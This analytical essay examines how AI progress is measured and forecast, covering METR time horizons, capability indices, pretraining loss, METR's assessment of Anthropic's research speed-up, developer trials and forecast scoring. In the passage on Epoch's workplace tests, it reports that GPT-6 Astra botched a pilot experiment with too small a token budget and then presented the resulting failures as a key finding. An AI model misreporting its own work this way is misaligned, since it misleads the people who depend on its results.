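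Over the full history, the effect on the doubling time is moderate. From GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon doubled 14.4 times in 84 months, or once every 5.8 months. If the 12 hours is five times too long and the two seconds is correct, the doubling time becomes 7.0 months. If it is 18 times too long, the largest gap METR found between contractors and the people who maintained its code, the doubling time becomes 8.2 months. Witkin's point is therefore a good reason to distrust estimates of the horizon's level and of how fast it grew over any short period, but not to doubt that it has grown enormously.

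*Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) objects that 50% is a low bar, that the graph covers only software, and that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will not keep doubling until college. A higher bar would delay the forecast. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is 3.4 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If that gap stays the same, 80% reliability at a given task length arrives a year after 50% reliability at the faster pace, or about two years after at the slower one. The delay for 99% reliability can't be estimated this way because the curves differ by a factor of twenty at that level.

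Forecasters can treat the restriction to software in the same way. METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, at different levels. Visual computer use is behind software by a factor of 40 to 100, which amounts to a lag of 19 to 24 months if both domains double every 3.6 months. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* lists possible limits to growth, such as shortages of energy and chips or problems whose answers software cannot check. These are good reasons to expect an eventual slowdown, but without estimates of when each limit would take effect, forecasters can't tell whether to lower the forecast for next year or the one for 2035.

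Others think the horizon understates what systems can do. One reason is that METR excludes failed human attempts. Another, from Cotra, is that the browser and the compiler went beyond what a plain reading of the measured horizons would suggest. However, those projects had unusually precise specifications. Transformer notes that among the tasks in METR's original study that take people a minute or longer, no system passed more than 30% of the messier half. A 161-hour forecast could thus be too low for a compiler and far too high for a project whose requirements change during the work.

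## Extending the scale with harder tasks and common indices

Much of the spread in a one-year forecast comes from uncertainty about how capable today's best systems are, so evaluators have good reason to want a scale that works above 16 hours. They can build longer tasks, require a higher success rate on existing tasks, link many tests into one index, or measure something other than completed tasks.

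### Adding longer tasks

METR added longer tasks for its update of 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that public systems reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that these horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

A horizon of 27 hours looks like slow progress compared with the 16 hours measured for Claude Mythos Preview in March. The two readings imply a doubling time of more than ten months, while growth at METR's new pace would have raised the horizon from 16 hours to about 75. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the readings come from different tasks. The new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks that take humans the same time, or the old suite may have overstated horizons near its ceiling. Working back from 27 hours at the new pace gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of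 about 5 hours in February, close to the lowest of METR's corrected estimates and well below the published 12 hours. A forecaster should therefore estimate the doubling time only from systems that attempted the same tasks.

The 27-hour estimate also depends on human times that are hard to verify. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and an expert's estimate is less reliable than a timed attempt. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's chart, published nine days after the update, allows for errors in human times. If the new times are off by as much as it allows, the 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. The doubling time would be more reliable because such errors barely affect it.

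Timing people on tasks becomes impractical as the tasks get longer. Two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the timed work behind METR's original paper. At the current pace of AI progress, doubling the length of the longest tasks extends a suite's useful life by only 3.6 months. A suite meant to last two years would need tasks about 100 times as long as the old 30-hour maximum. Each of those tasks would take a person roughly 18 months of full-time work, so timing even one attempt would use up most of the two years.

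A longer suite also needs many tasks near the horizon, because METR's success curve is so shallow. If n independent tasks have lengths close to the horizon h, the standard error of log h is about

2 / (b√n)

where b is the slope of the curve. With Opus 4.6's slope of 0.6, 20 such tasks give a 95% interval that extends a factor of 4.3 in each direction. Fifty tasks narrow it to a factor of 2.5, and 200 to a factor of 1.6. This calculation treats the human times and the slope as known, so a real interval would be wider.

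Human performance can limit what a test measures. Kinniment and colleagues report that systems usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, ranking it against them cannot show further improvement. An optimisation task can still separate strong systems if the evaluator records how much faster each one makes a program, instead of a pass or a fail. But these scores have no obvious conversion into hours of human work, because nobody knows how long a person would need to reach a result that no person has reached.

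The update also included open-ended tasks that a program cannot score, and systems did worse on these. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then judged. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades are more useful to a forecaster than the first finding because they show a direction of change, but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

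Tasks that need human judgement to grade matter because developers can train systems directly on work that a program can check. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Adding only checkable tasks would extend the scale where systems improve most easily, but judgement tasks require human graders, who are slow and can disagree. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, which helps to explain why an update reporting rapid progress also has "harder to measure" in its title.

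### Reading the suite at a stricter success rate

An evaluator can also keep the same tasks and measure the length of task a system completes 80% of the time. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, 2.4 doublings below the 16-hour line. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 80% horizon would take about eight and a half months to reach that line. This stricter measure is also closer to what an employer needs, since a worker who fails half the time requires constant checking.

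The extra room is less useful than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. In its January note, METR said that a more flexible curve that never rises with task length would be better for measuring other success rates. It had not adopted one, partly because the task suite was too small to support more parameters and partly because of computing time. Reproducing the results already took something like 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the confidence intervals.

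Measuring a horizon at a higher success rate also requires more tasks for the same precision. The information in one pass or failure is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 at even odds, 0.16 at 80% and about 0.01 at 99%. An 80% horizon therefore needs about 1.6 times as many tasks near the relevant length as a 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon needs about 25 times as many.

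METR's curve would put the 99% horizon for Opus 4.6 at about 20 seconds. METR notes that measuring this would require very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. Each band of task lengths also requires about 300 varied tasks. If each band spans a factor of four, the range from one minute to 30 hours takes six bands, or 1,800 tasks, about eight times as many as Time Horizon 1.1 has.

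Nearly all of those tasks would also have to be free of faults. A system that truly succeeds 99% of the time fails about three tasks in 300. If three of the others are broken, it fails six, and its measured rate drops to 98%. The evaluator then concludes that the system's 99% horizon lies below that band.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow much the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates. But the two-parameter curve used to estimate those horizons partly ties them together, so their similar growth is weak evidence about the 99% horizon. Rare failures could have causes that barely affect the 50% horizon, such as a misread instruction, and developers might fix these causes faster or more slowly than they increase the length of tasks that models can complete.

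### Linking tests through shared systems

A developer may stop running an old test when its systems pass nearly everything, and weak systems may never attempt the new one. Item response theory can still place all of them on one scale, provided some systems took both tests. In its simplest form, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the share of tasks a system passes, a is its ability and d is the difficulty of the test.

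Suppose system A took only an easy test, system C took only a hard one, and system B took both:

| System | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 4 |

The scale needs a starting point, so we set the easy test's difficulty to 0. A's score of 50% corresponds to log odds of 0, so A's ability is 0. B's 88% corresponds to log odds of 2, so B's ability is 2. On the hard test, B's 27% corresponds to log odds of −1, so that test has difficulty 3. C's 73% on the same test corresponds to log odds of 1, so C's ability is 4. Although A and C never took the same test, the model predicts that C would score 98% on the easy test and A would score 5% on the hard one.

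The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, applies this idea to many public benchmarks at once. The main difference from METR's chart, as Nguyen and Fithian explain, is that METR ties ability to an outside quantity, human time. Epoch does not, so it can combine tests for which nobody has timed a person, but its scores have no meaning outside the index. METR now also has an index, the METR Capability Index, and describes the modelling in an appendix to the November update.

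Linking cannot remove the ceiling of the hardest test. If system D passes everything on the hard test, the model places it above C but cannot estimate how far above. The index needs a third test that D partly fails, and some system with an intermediate score on both the hard test and the third test. Evaluators who introduce the third test late may have to run older systems on it to make the link. If an index combines 40 tests but the best systems have saturated 38 of them, its top end reflects performance on the other two.

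Small differences between scores near a test's ceiling also count for too much. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 correct answers to 99 raises the log odds by 0.7, about the same as going from 50 to 67. One mislabelled question can therefore change a leading system's log odds as much as 17 more correct answers would change a mid-scoring system's.

Errors in a link also carry upwards. If B had trained on problems like those in the easy test and scored 95% instead of 88%, its estimated ability would rise from 2 to 2.9. The hard test would then seem more difficult, and C's estimated ability would rise to 4.9 even though C's results had not changed. Using many shared systems makes the index less dependent on any one of them, but it does not help if developers train all of them on the easier tests, or if the tests draw on abilities that don't rise together.

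An index that combines companies can hide what happened at each of them. In 2024, the highest ECI score began rising roughly twice as fast. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, attributes that change to OpenAI's models alone, which overtook the others when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up only in late 2025. On this reading, two companies each sped up once, possibly for the same reason. A forecaster who instead sees two general accelerations would expect too much from the next one.

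Forecasters who want results in hours sometimes convert ECI scores into METR horizons, using systems that have both. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared converted 80% horizons with figures the developers had measured on their own work. The converted values were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. The conversion may also contribute, because for the newest systems it extrapolates beyond the range where METR could measure horizons well. Either way, converting an index score into hours doesn't add evidence about long tasks.

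### Pretraining loss and the earthquake parallel

Older earthquake magnitude scales also saturated. They measured the height of seismic waves of a particular period, such as 20 seconds for surface waves. In the largest earthquakes, much of the additional energy goes into waves with longer periods, so the measured height almost stops growing. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and the Chilean earthquake of 1960 both had surface-wave magnitudes of about 8.3.

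In 1979, Thomas Hanks and Hiroo Kanamori introduced the moment magnitude scale, which they based on the seismic moment:

M₀ = μAD

Here μ is the rigidity of the rock, A is the area of the fault that slipped, and D is the average distance it slipped. On the new scale, San Francisco is about 7.9 and Chile is 9.5, so Chile's seismic moment was roughly 250 times as large. The new scale roughly agreed with the old ones for moderate earthquakes, so seismologists could keep using earlier records.

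The nearest candidate for such a quantity in AI is pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) ∑ log pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the same measure with the logarithm undone, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. A loss of 0.9, in natural logarithms, means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

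The measure doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans, and it has no hardest task. It has a floor, however, because part of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. For example, a programmer might have named a variable "total" or "sum", and nothing earlier in the file would show which. Nobody knows exactly where the floor lies for a given collection of text.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this measure for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, using a fixed set of unseen data from OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, the loss falls more in nine months than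 it did in the three years before February 2026. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

The jump may reflect OpenAI's circumstances more than AI progress in general. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that publicly known events largely explain it and that METR should have included this explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then a model known as Spud arrived around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its pretraining problems, OpenAI could apply the accumulated research and use its spare computing power to scale up several times in quick succession.

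On this account, much of the acceleration would be a one-off catch-up. If the two slow years and the nine fast months are treated as one period, the loss fell by about 0.16 in 2.75 years, or 0.059 a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier pace instead of seven times. Anthropic's results give this account some support. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The remaining acceleration could still be real, and data from a few more models would help show whether the faster pace lasts once the backlog is gone.

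Part of the curve could also be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model gives a short text a probability of one in 16. The loss per token is 0.69 if the text is split into four tokens and 1.39 if it is split into two, although the prediction is equally good. Measuring loss per character would avoid this. Ord also suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its set of unseen data is small.

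A more basic weakness is that the loss leaves out what systems learn after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, points out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. The figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports from that reply show how much this matters. They pair OpenAI models' losses with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

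| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but the third-highest index score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

The 2026 jump provides a further test. According to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in the Epoch index or its own. Different units cannot explain this. If capability were any smooth function g of the loss L, its rate of change would be

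dg/dt = g′(L) × dL/dt

Since g′(L) is the same just before and just after the break, a sevenfold change in the speed of the loss would appear as a sevenfold change in the speed of capability growth on any smooth scale. Something besides the loss must therefore affect the indices, unless the break is an artefact or the indices are too coarse to show it. In a note of 5 December, METR proposes that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while the loss barely changes, and the balance between this skill and lower loss has varied over time among OpenAI's models.

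A replacement scale should agree with the old one where the old one worked, as moment magnitude did for earthquakes. Pretraining loss does not meet this requirement. On METR's task suite, time horizons rose 34-fold, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, both well below the suite's ceiling. Yet Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came after GPT-5.

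Seismologists could replace their scale because they agreed on what made one earthquake larger than another, and they could estimate the fault's area and slip in several independent ways. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about capability. The word covers coding, research judgement and many other kinds of work, and a system can improve at one much faster than at another. Even a shared measure of loss would need a common text. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, as oaoage notes. If they published a common text, it could end up in the training data, and a model trained on it would predict it too well.

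## Evidence from outside task suites

Forecasters can also look at how AI changes work that people were already doing, such as how fast a company's research advances or whether an employer would accept what a system produces. Nobody has to build a 100-hour task to collect this evidence. However, it measures different things from a time horizon, and most kinds have a ceiling of their own:

| Evidence | What it measures | Its own ceiling | Likely error |
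|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment inside a company | How fast the company's models improve | The company's benchmarks, as they saturate | Either direction |
| Trial of developers with and without AI | Time saved on real tasks | Work that people will no longer do without AI | Too low |
| Test on an employer's own tasks | Quality of finished work | The standard expected of staff | Either direction |
| Staff survey | How much faster people feel | None | Too high |
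| Share of code written by AI | Who or what writes the code | 100% | Too high, if read as a gain in speed |

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time workers spent 11 weeks on the project, held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

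METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence for the speedup is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

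The speed-up could be a one-off jump, like the catch-up that may explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and reports that the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. So the best evidence that the faster pace has lasted comes from systems that outsiders cannot test.

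METR guesses AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. The true acceleration could be smaller than METR's estimate if the earlier period was unusually slow. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

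Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence, so Anthropic could not use the redactions to hide an unwelcome conclusion. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't judge between these without seeing the evidence, so for them the doubling is one well-informed team's judgement rather than a measurement they can repeat.

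METR disclosed some limits on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

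Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate its progress. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors tend to like fast progress. But its safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling of progress, which gives it a reason to report less. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that its private central estimate was just below two, though the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement gave only an upper bound, so a forecaster who took it to mean 1.3 or 1.5 had no way to discover the error.

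### Developers with and without AI

A controlled trial can measure the effect of AI without relying on what a company reports about itself. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR had 16 experienced programmers list a total of 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. If the programmers had chosen, they would have saved AI for the tasks that suit it, and the comparison would have reflected differences between the tasks as well as the effect of AI.

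The programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

That slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it is not evidence about current ones. In early 2026, METR reported from a follow-up study that newer models appeared to speed developers up materially. It also said that the study design had become unreliable because some developers were declining to take part or withholding particular tasks. They expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it by hand.

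Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves 25% of the developer's time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the trial covers six tasks, only one of which benefits, and the measured saving is about 8%. Random assignment cannot correct for the loss of the tasks with the largest effects, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

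Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, so time per task no longer shows how much they produce. If three agents work simultaneously on separate tasks and each takes four hours, the developer finishes three tasks in four hours. A record of time per task would still show four hours for each, the same as for a person who spent four hours on one task without AI.

Both problems make the measured benefit too small, and both get worse as AI improves. The trial's scale has no upper limit, but the trial needs people willing to work without AI, and they become harder to find as the tools become more useful. METR is exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. Transcripts show what the agent did, but an analyst still has to estimate how long a person would have taken, so the problem of unreliable human times remains.

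### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI has tested AI on the regular work of its own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that each task's rubric lists what Epoch would require of an employee, and that a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Like the open-ended tasks in METR's November update, this work needs human graders.

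*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average, but GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

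A high index score therefore shows that a system beats other systems on the index's tests, but not whether people could use its work without checking it. Systems with similar total scores can also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores for an earlier pair of models, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software tests alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

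A rubric score of 82% is also further from automation than it suggests, because the requirements the systems miss tend to be the hard ones. In the October round, the systems proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

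Epoch's results can also understate progress. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes every task that AI masters, "none met the standard" will be true of every future round, however much of the organisation's work AI has taken over. A forecaster would learn more from the number of tasks Epoch has removed and from scores on a fixed list of tasks. The leaders averaged 65% in October, so if Epoch kept the tasks and grading the same, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's gained none.

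### Staff surveys and counts of code

Surveys are cheap to run and have no ceiling, since respondents can report a speedup of any size. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models had not automated research. METR (2026) found that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because it was poorly framed and had too few respondents and answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own evaluations.

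People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers using AI took about 1.5 times as long as they believed. *wunan's shortform* cites that trial as a reason to doubt a survey in which Anthropic's heaviest users of AI reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three. Correcting for an error of the same size would reduce the median to about 1.3, but nobody knows whether that correction applies to different people using better tools. The mean is even less reliable, because a few very high answers can pull it up.

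Respondents may also have different quantities in mind. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines "4x" to mean that the company would do equally well without AI if each technical employee could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. In April, its author considered a speed-up that large very unlikely. Someone who means only that they write code four times faster is making a much smaller claim.

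Even an accurate figure for staff speed is not a figure for AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how the two are related. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. If each used to supply half the growth and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, then

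research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With compute unchanged, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a smaller increase in algorithmic progress and gets a range of 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas, so sustaining the faster pace takes more labour every month, and Cotra's final guess is about ten times. A forecaster who took a report that staff work ten times faster to mean that AI progress is ten times faster would overestimate progress by a factor of five.

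Figures for code have a similar problem. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. The figures were unaudited and came out days after Anthropic filed to go public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it counts lines without regard to their quality.

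The share of code written by AI can't exceed 100%, and even at 100% engineers might not work much faster. If writing code takes 30% of an engineer's week and AI reduces that to nothing, the engineer works only about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70% takes as long as before. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August Claude was writing a "large majority" of Anthropic's merged code, although the company did not believe at the time that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

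Other company figures are more informative. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about three times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The test has no pass mark and so no obvious ceiling. But it covers only one narrow skill, and Anthropic both runs it and benefits from the result.

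### Combining evidence from the same source

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to combine evidence. The analyst starts with the odds of one hypothesis against another and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For two pieces of evidence, A and B, the combined ratio is

LR(A and B) = P(A | H₁) / P(A | H₂) × P(B | A, H₁) / P(B | A, H₂)

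The second fraction measures how surprising B is given A. Analysts often leave A out, which is correct only if A and B are independent under each hypothesis.

Suppose a forecaster is comparing two hypotheses, that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled (H₁) and that it has risen by only a fifth (H₂). Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected something close to H₂ for 2026. The forecaster gives H₁ odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The company's internal index then rises steeply, which the forecaster would expect with 90% probability under H₁ and 30% under H₂. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and the probability of H₁ rises to 43%.

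Next, the staff, who have seen the index, report that AI has greatly increased their speed. Taken alone, this report also has a probability of 90% under H₁ and 30% under H₂, and multiplying the odds by 3 again would give 9 to 4, or 69%. But a rising score makes people feel productive under either hypothesis. Suppose that, once the index has risen, the staff would report a large speed-up with 95% probability under H₁ and 80% under H₂. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, and the probability of H₁ rises from 43% to 47%. A trial at another company with a likelihood ratio of 2 would be stronger evidence, raising the probability from 43% to 60%.

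The actual evidence has the same problem. Cotra finds that the estimate of a tenfold labour speed-up matches "surprisingly well" with informal reports from Anthropic staff of about 12 times. But that estimate starts from METR's finding of doubled progress, which was based on Anthropic's data and interviews with its staff. The match is some evidence that the company's figures are consistent, but it would probably also appear if people there shared an exaggerated view of their progress. Anthropic's February case had a similar weakness. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the case relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and the staff survey, all non-public and from one company.

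Public charts of AI progress can agree and still mislead, because capability indices and time horizons both rely heavily on tasks that a program can score. If training on such tasks raises scores more than it raises general ability, all the charts will overstate progress in general ability.

Evidence from a separate source must also bear on the question. Epoch's graders do not depend on Anthropic's data, but a model would be about as likely to fall short of an employee's standard in November whether or not its developer's progress had doubled in speed. Epoch's result should therefore barely change a forecaster's view of the speed-up, although it matters a great deal for forecasting when AI will replace office staff. Public counts of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, which METR researchers examined in August, also come from outside the companies and bear more directly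 on whether research is moving faster. However, these counts lag behind the work and rise when more people look for discoveries.

A forecaster can avoid most double counting by grouping the evidence by origin before assigning likelihood ratios. METR's assessment, the AECI trend, the staff reports and the code figures go into one group for Anthropic, which gets a single ratio. That ratio should be larger than the ratio for the strongest item alone, but usually much smaller than the product of the four separate ratios.

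## Making and scoring forecasts when the measure may fail

Forecasters need to state their views on AI progress in a form that others can check later. "The best 50% horizon will pass 32 hours by the end of 2026" does not specify how to score the forecast if METR can no longer measure 32 hours by then. The forecaster might be right and never get a result, or get one from a different set of tasks.

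### Three probabilities instead of one

That forecast combines three questions: what the best systems can do, what figure METR will publish, and whether METR's measure will last until the deadline. A forecaster can assign a separate probability to each.

An informal poll of METR staff in late 2025 came close to doing this. The longest published horizon was then 2 hours 42 minutes. On average, 12 respondents gave a 68% chance that the best horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Both forecasts assumed that METR would still report something like its existing measure. The staff put the chance of a clear result at only about 60%, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. Traders quoted the poll results under *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold.

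The chance that METR would report more than 32 hours on a comparable measure was therefore 0.6 × 0.29, or 17%. A forecast of ability needs one more number, the chance of passing 32 hours if the measure fails. It should be higher than 29%, because a suite short of long tasks is most likely to fail when systems become too strong for it. If it is 55%, then

P(true horizon above 32 hours) = 0.6 × 0.29 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.39

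The full forecast is 39% for the ability, 17% for the report and 40% for the measure failing. Taking the poll's 29% as a forecast of ability would give an estimate ten points too low.

By early December 2026, METR had published a horizon of 27 hours on new tasks, above the first threshold and below the second. If those tasks count, the staff had given a 68% chance to passing the first threshold and a 71% chance to staying below the second. Two results are weak evidence of skill, and the year still had weeks left. Early in the year, prices on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* were similar, at 71% for 16 hours and 23% for 32, but a trader had posted the poll there too, so the agreement adds little evidence.

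### Scoring "at least 16 hours"

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A perfect forecast scores zero, and worse forecasts score further below zero. Forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects an average score of −0.61 from saying 70% and −0.76 from saying 90%.

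If all that anyone knows about the outcome H is that it was at least 16 hours, the scorer uses the probability given to everything from 16 hours up:

score = ln P(H ≥ 16)

A forecaster who gave this 30% scores −1.20, and one who gave it 70% scores −0.36. How they spread their probability above 16 hours doesn't affect their scores, because the record doesn't show whether the true horizon was closer to 20 hours or 2,000. Recording the outcome as exactly 16 hours would favour forecasters who expected a figure close to 16, even if the true horizon was 40.

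Both scores remain valid if the question was what METR would publish. If the question was the model's actual ability, METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true horizon was below 16 hours. A scorer can therefore weight each forecaster's score for "above 16" by 60% and the score for "below 16" by 40%. This reduces the 70% forecaster's lead from 0.85 to 0.17.

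### Why cancelling a question favours slow forecasts

Organisers often cancel a question and return any stakes when the measure breaks. Cancelling isn't neutral when fast progress breaks the measure.

Suppose an organiser asks 100 questions about whether a horizon will pass some limit, and it does so in 70 of them. In 56 of those 70 the test also stops working, and the organiser cancels. The 44 questions left include 14 where the horizon passed the limit and 30 where it did not. The average scores are:

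| Forecast on every question | All 100 questions | The 44 left |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.61 | −0.93 |
| 30% | −0.95 | −0.63 |

The forecaster who was right about AI gets a worse record than the one who expected slow progress, whose errors mostly go unscored. Asking more questions doesn't fix this. Among the questions that can still be scored, the best constant forecast is 14 out of 44, or 32%, so forecasters who care about their scores will learn to say 32% when they believe 70%.

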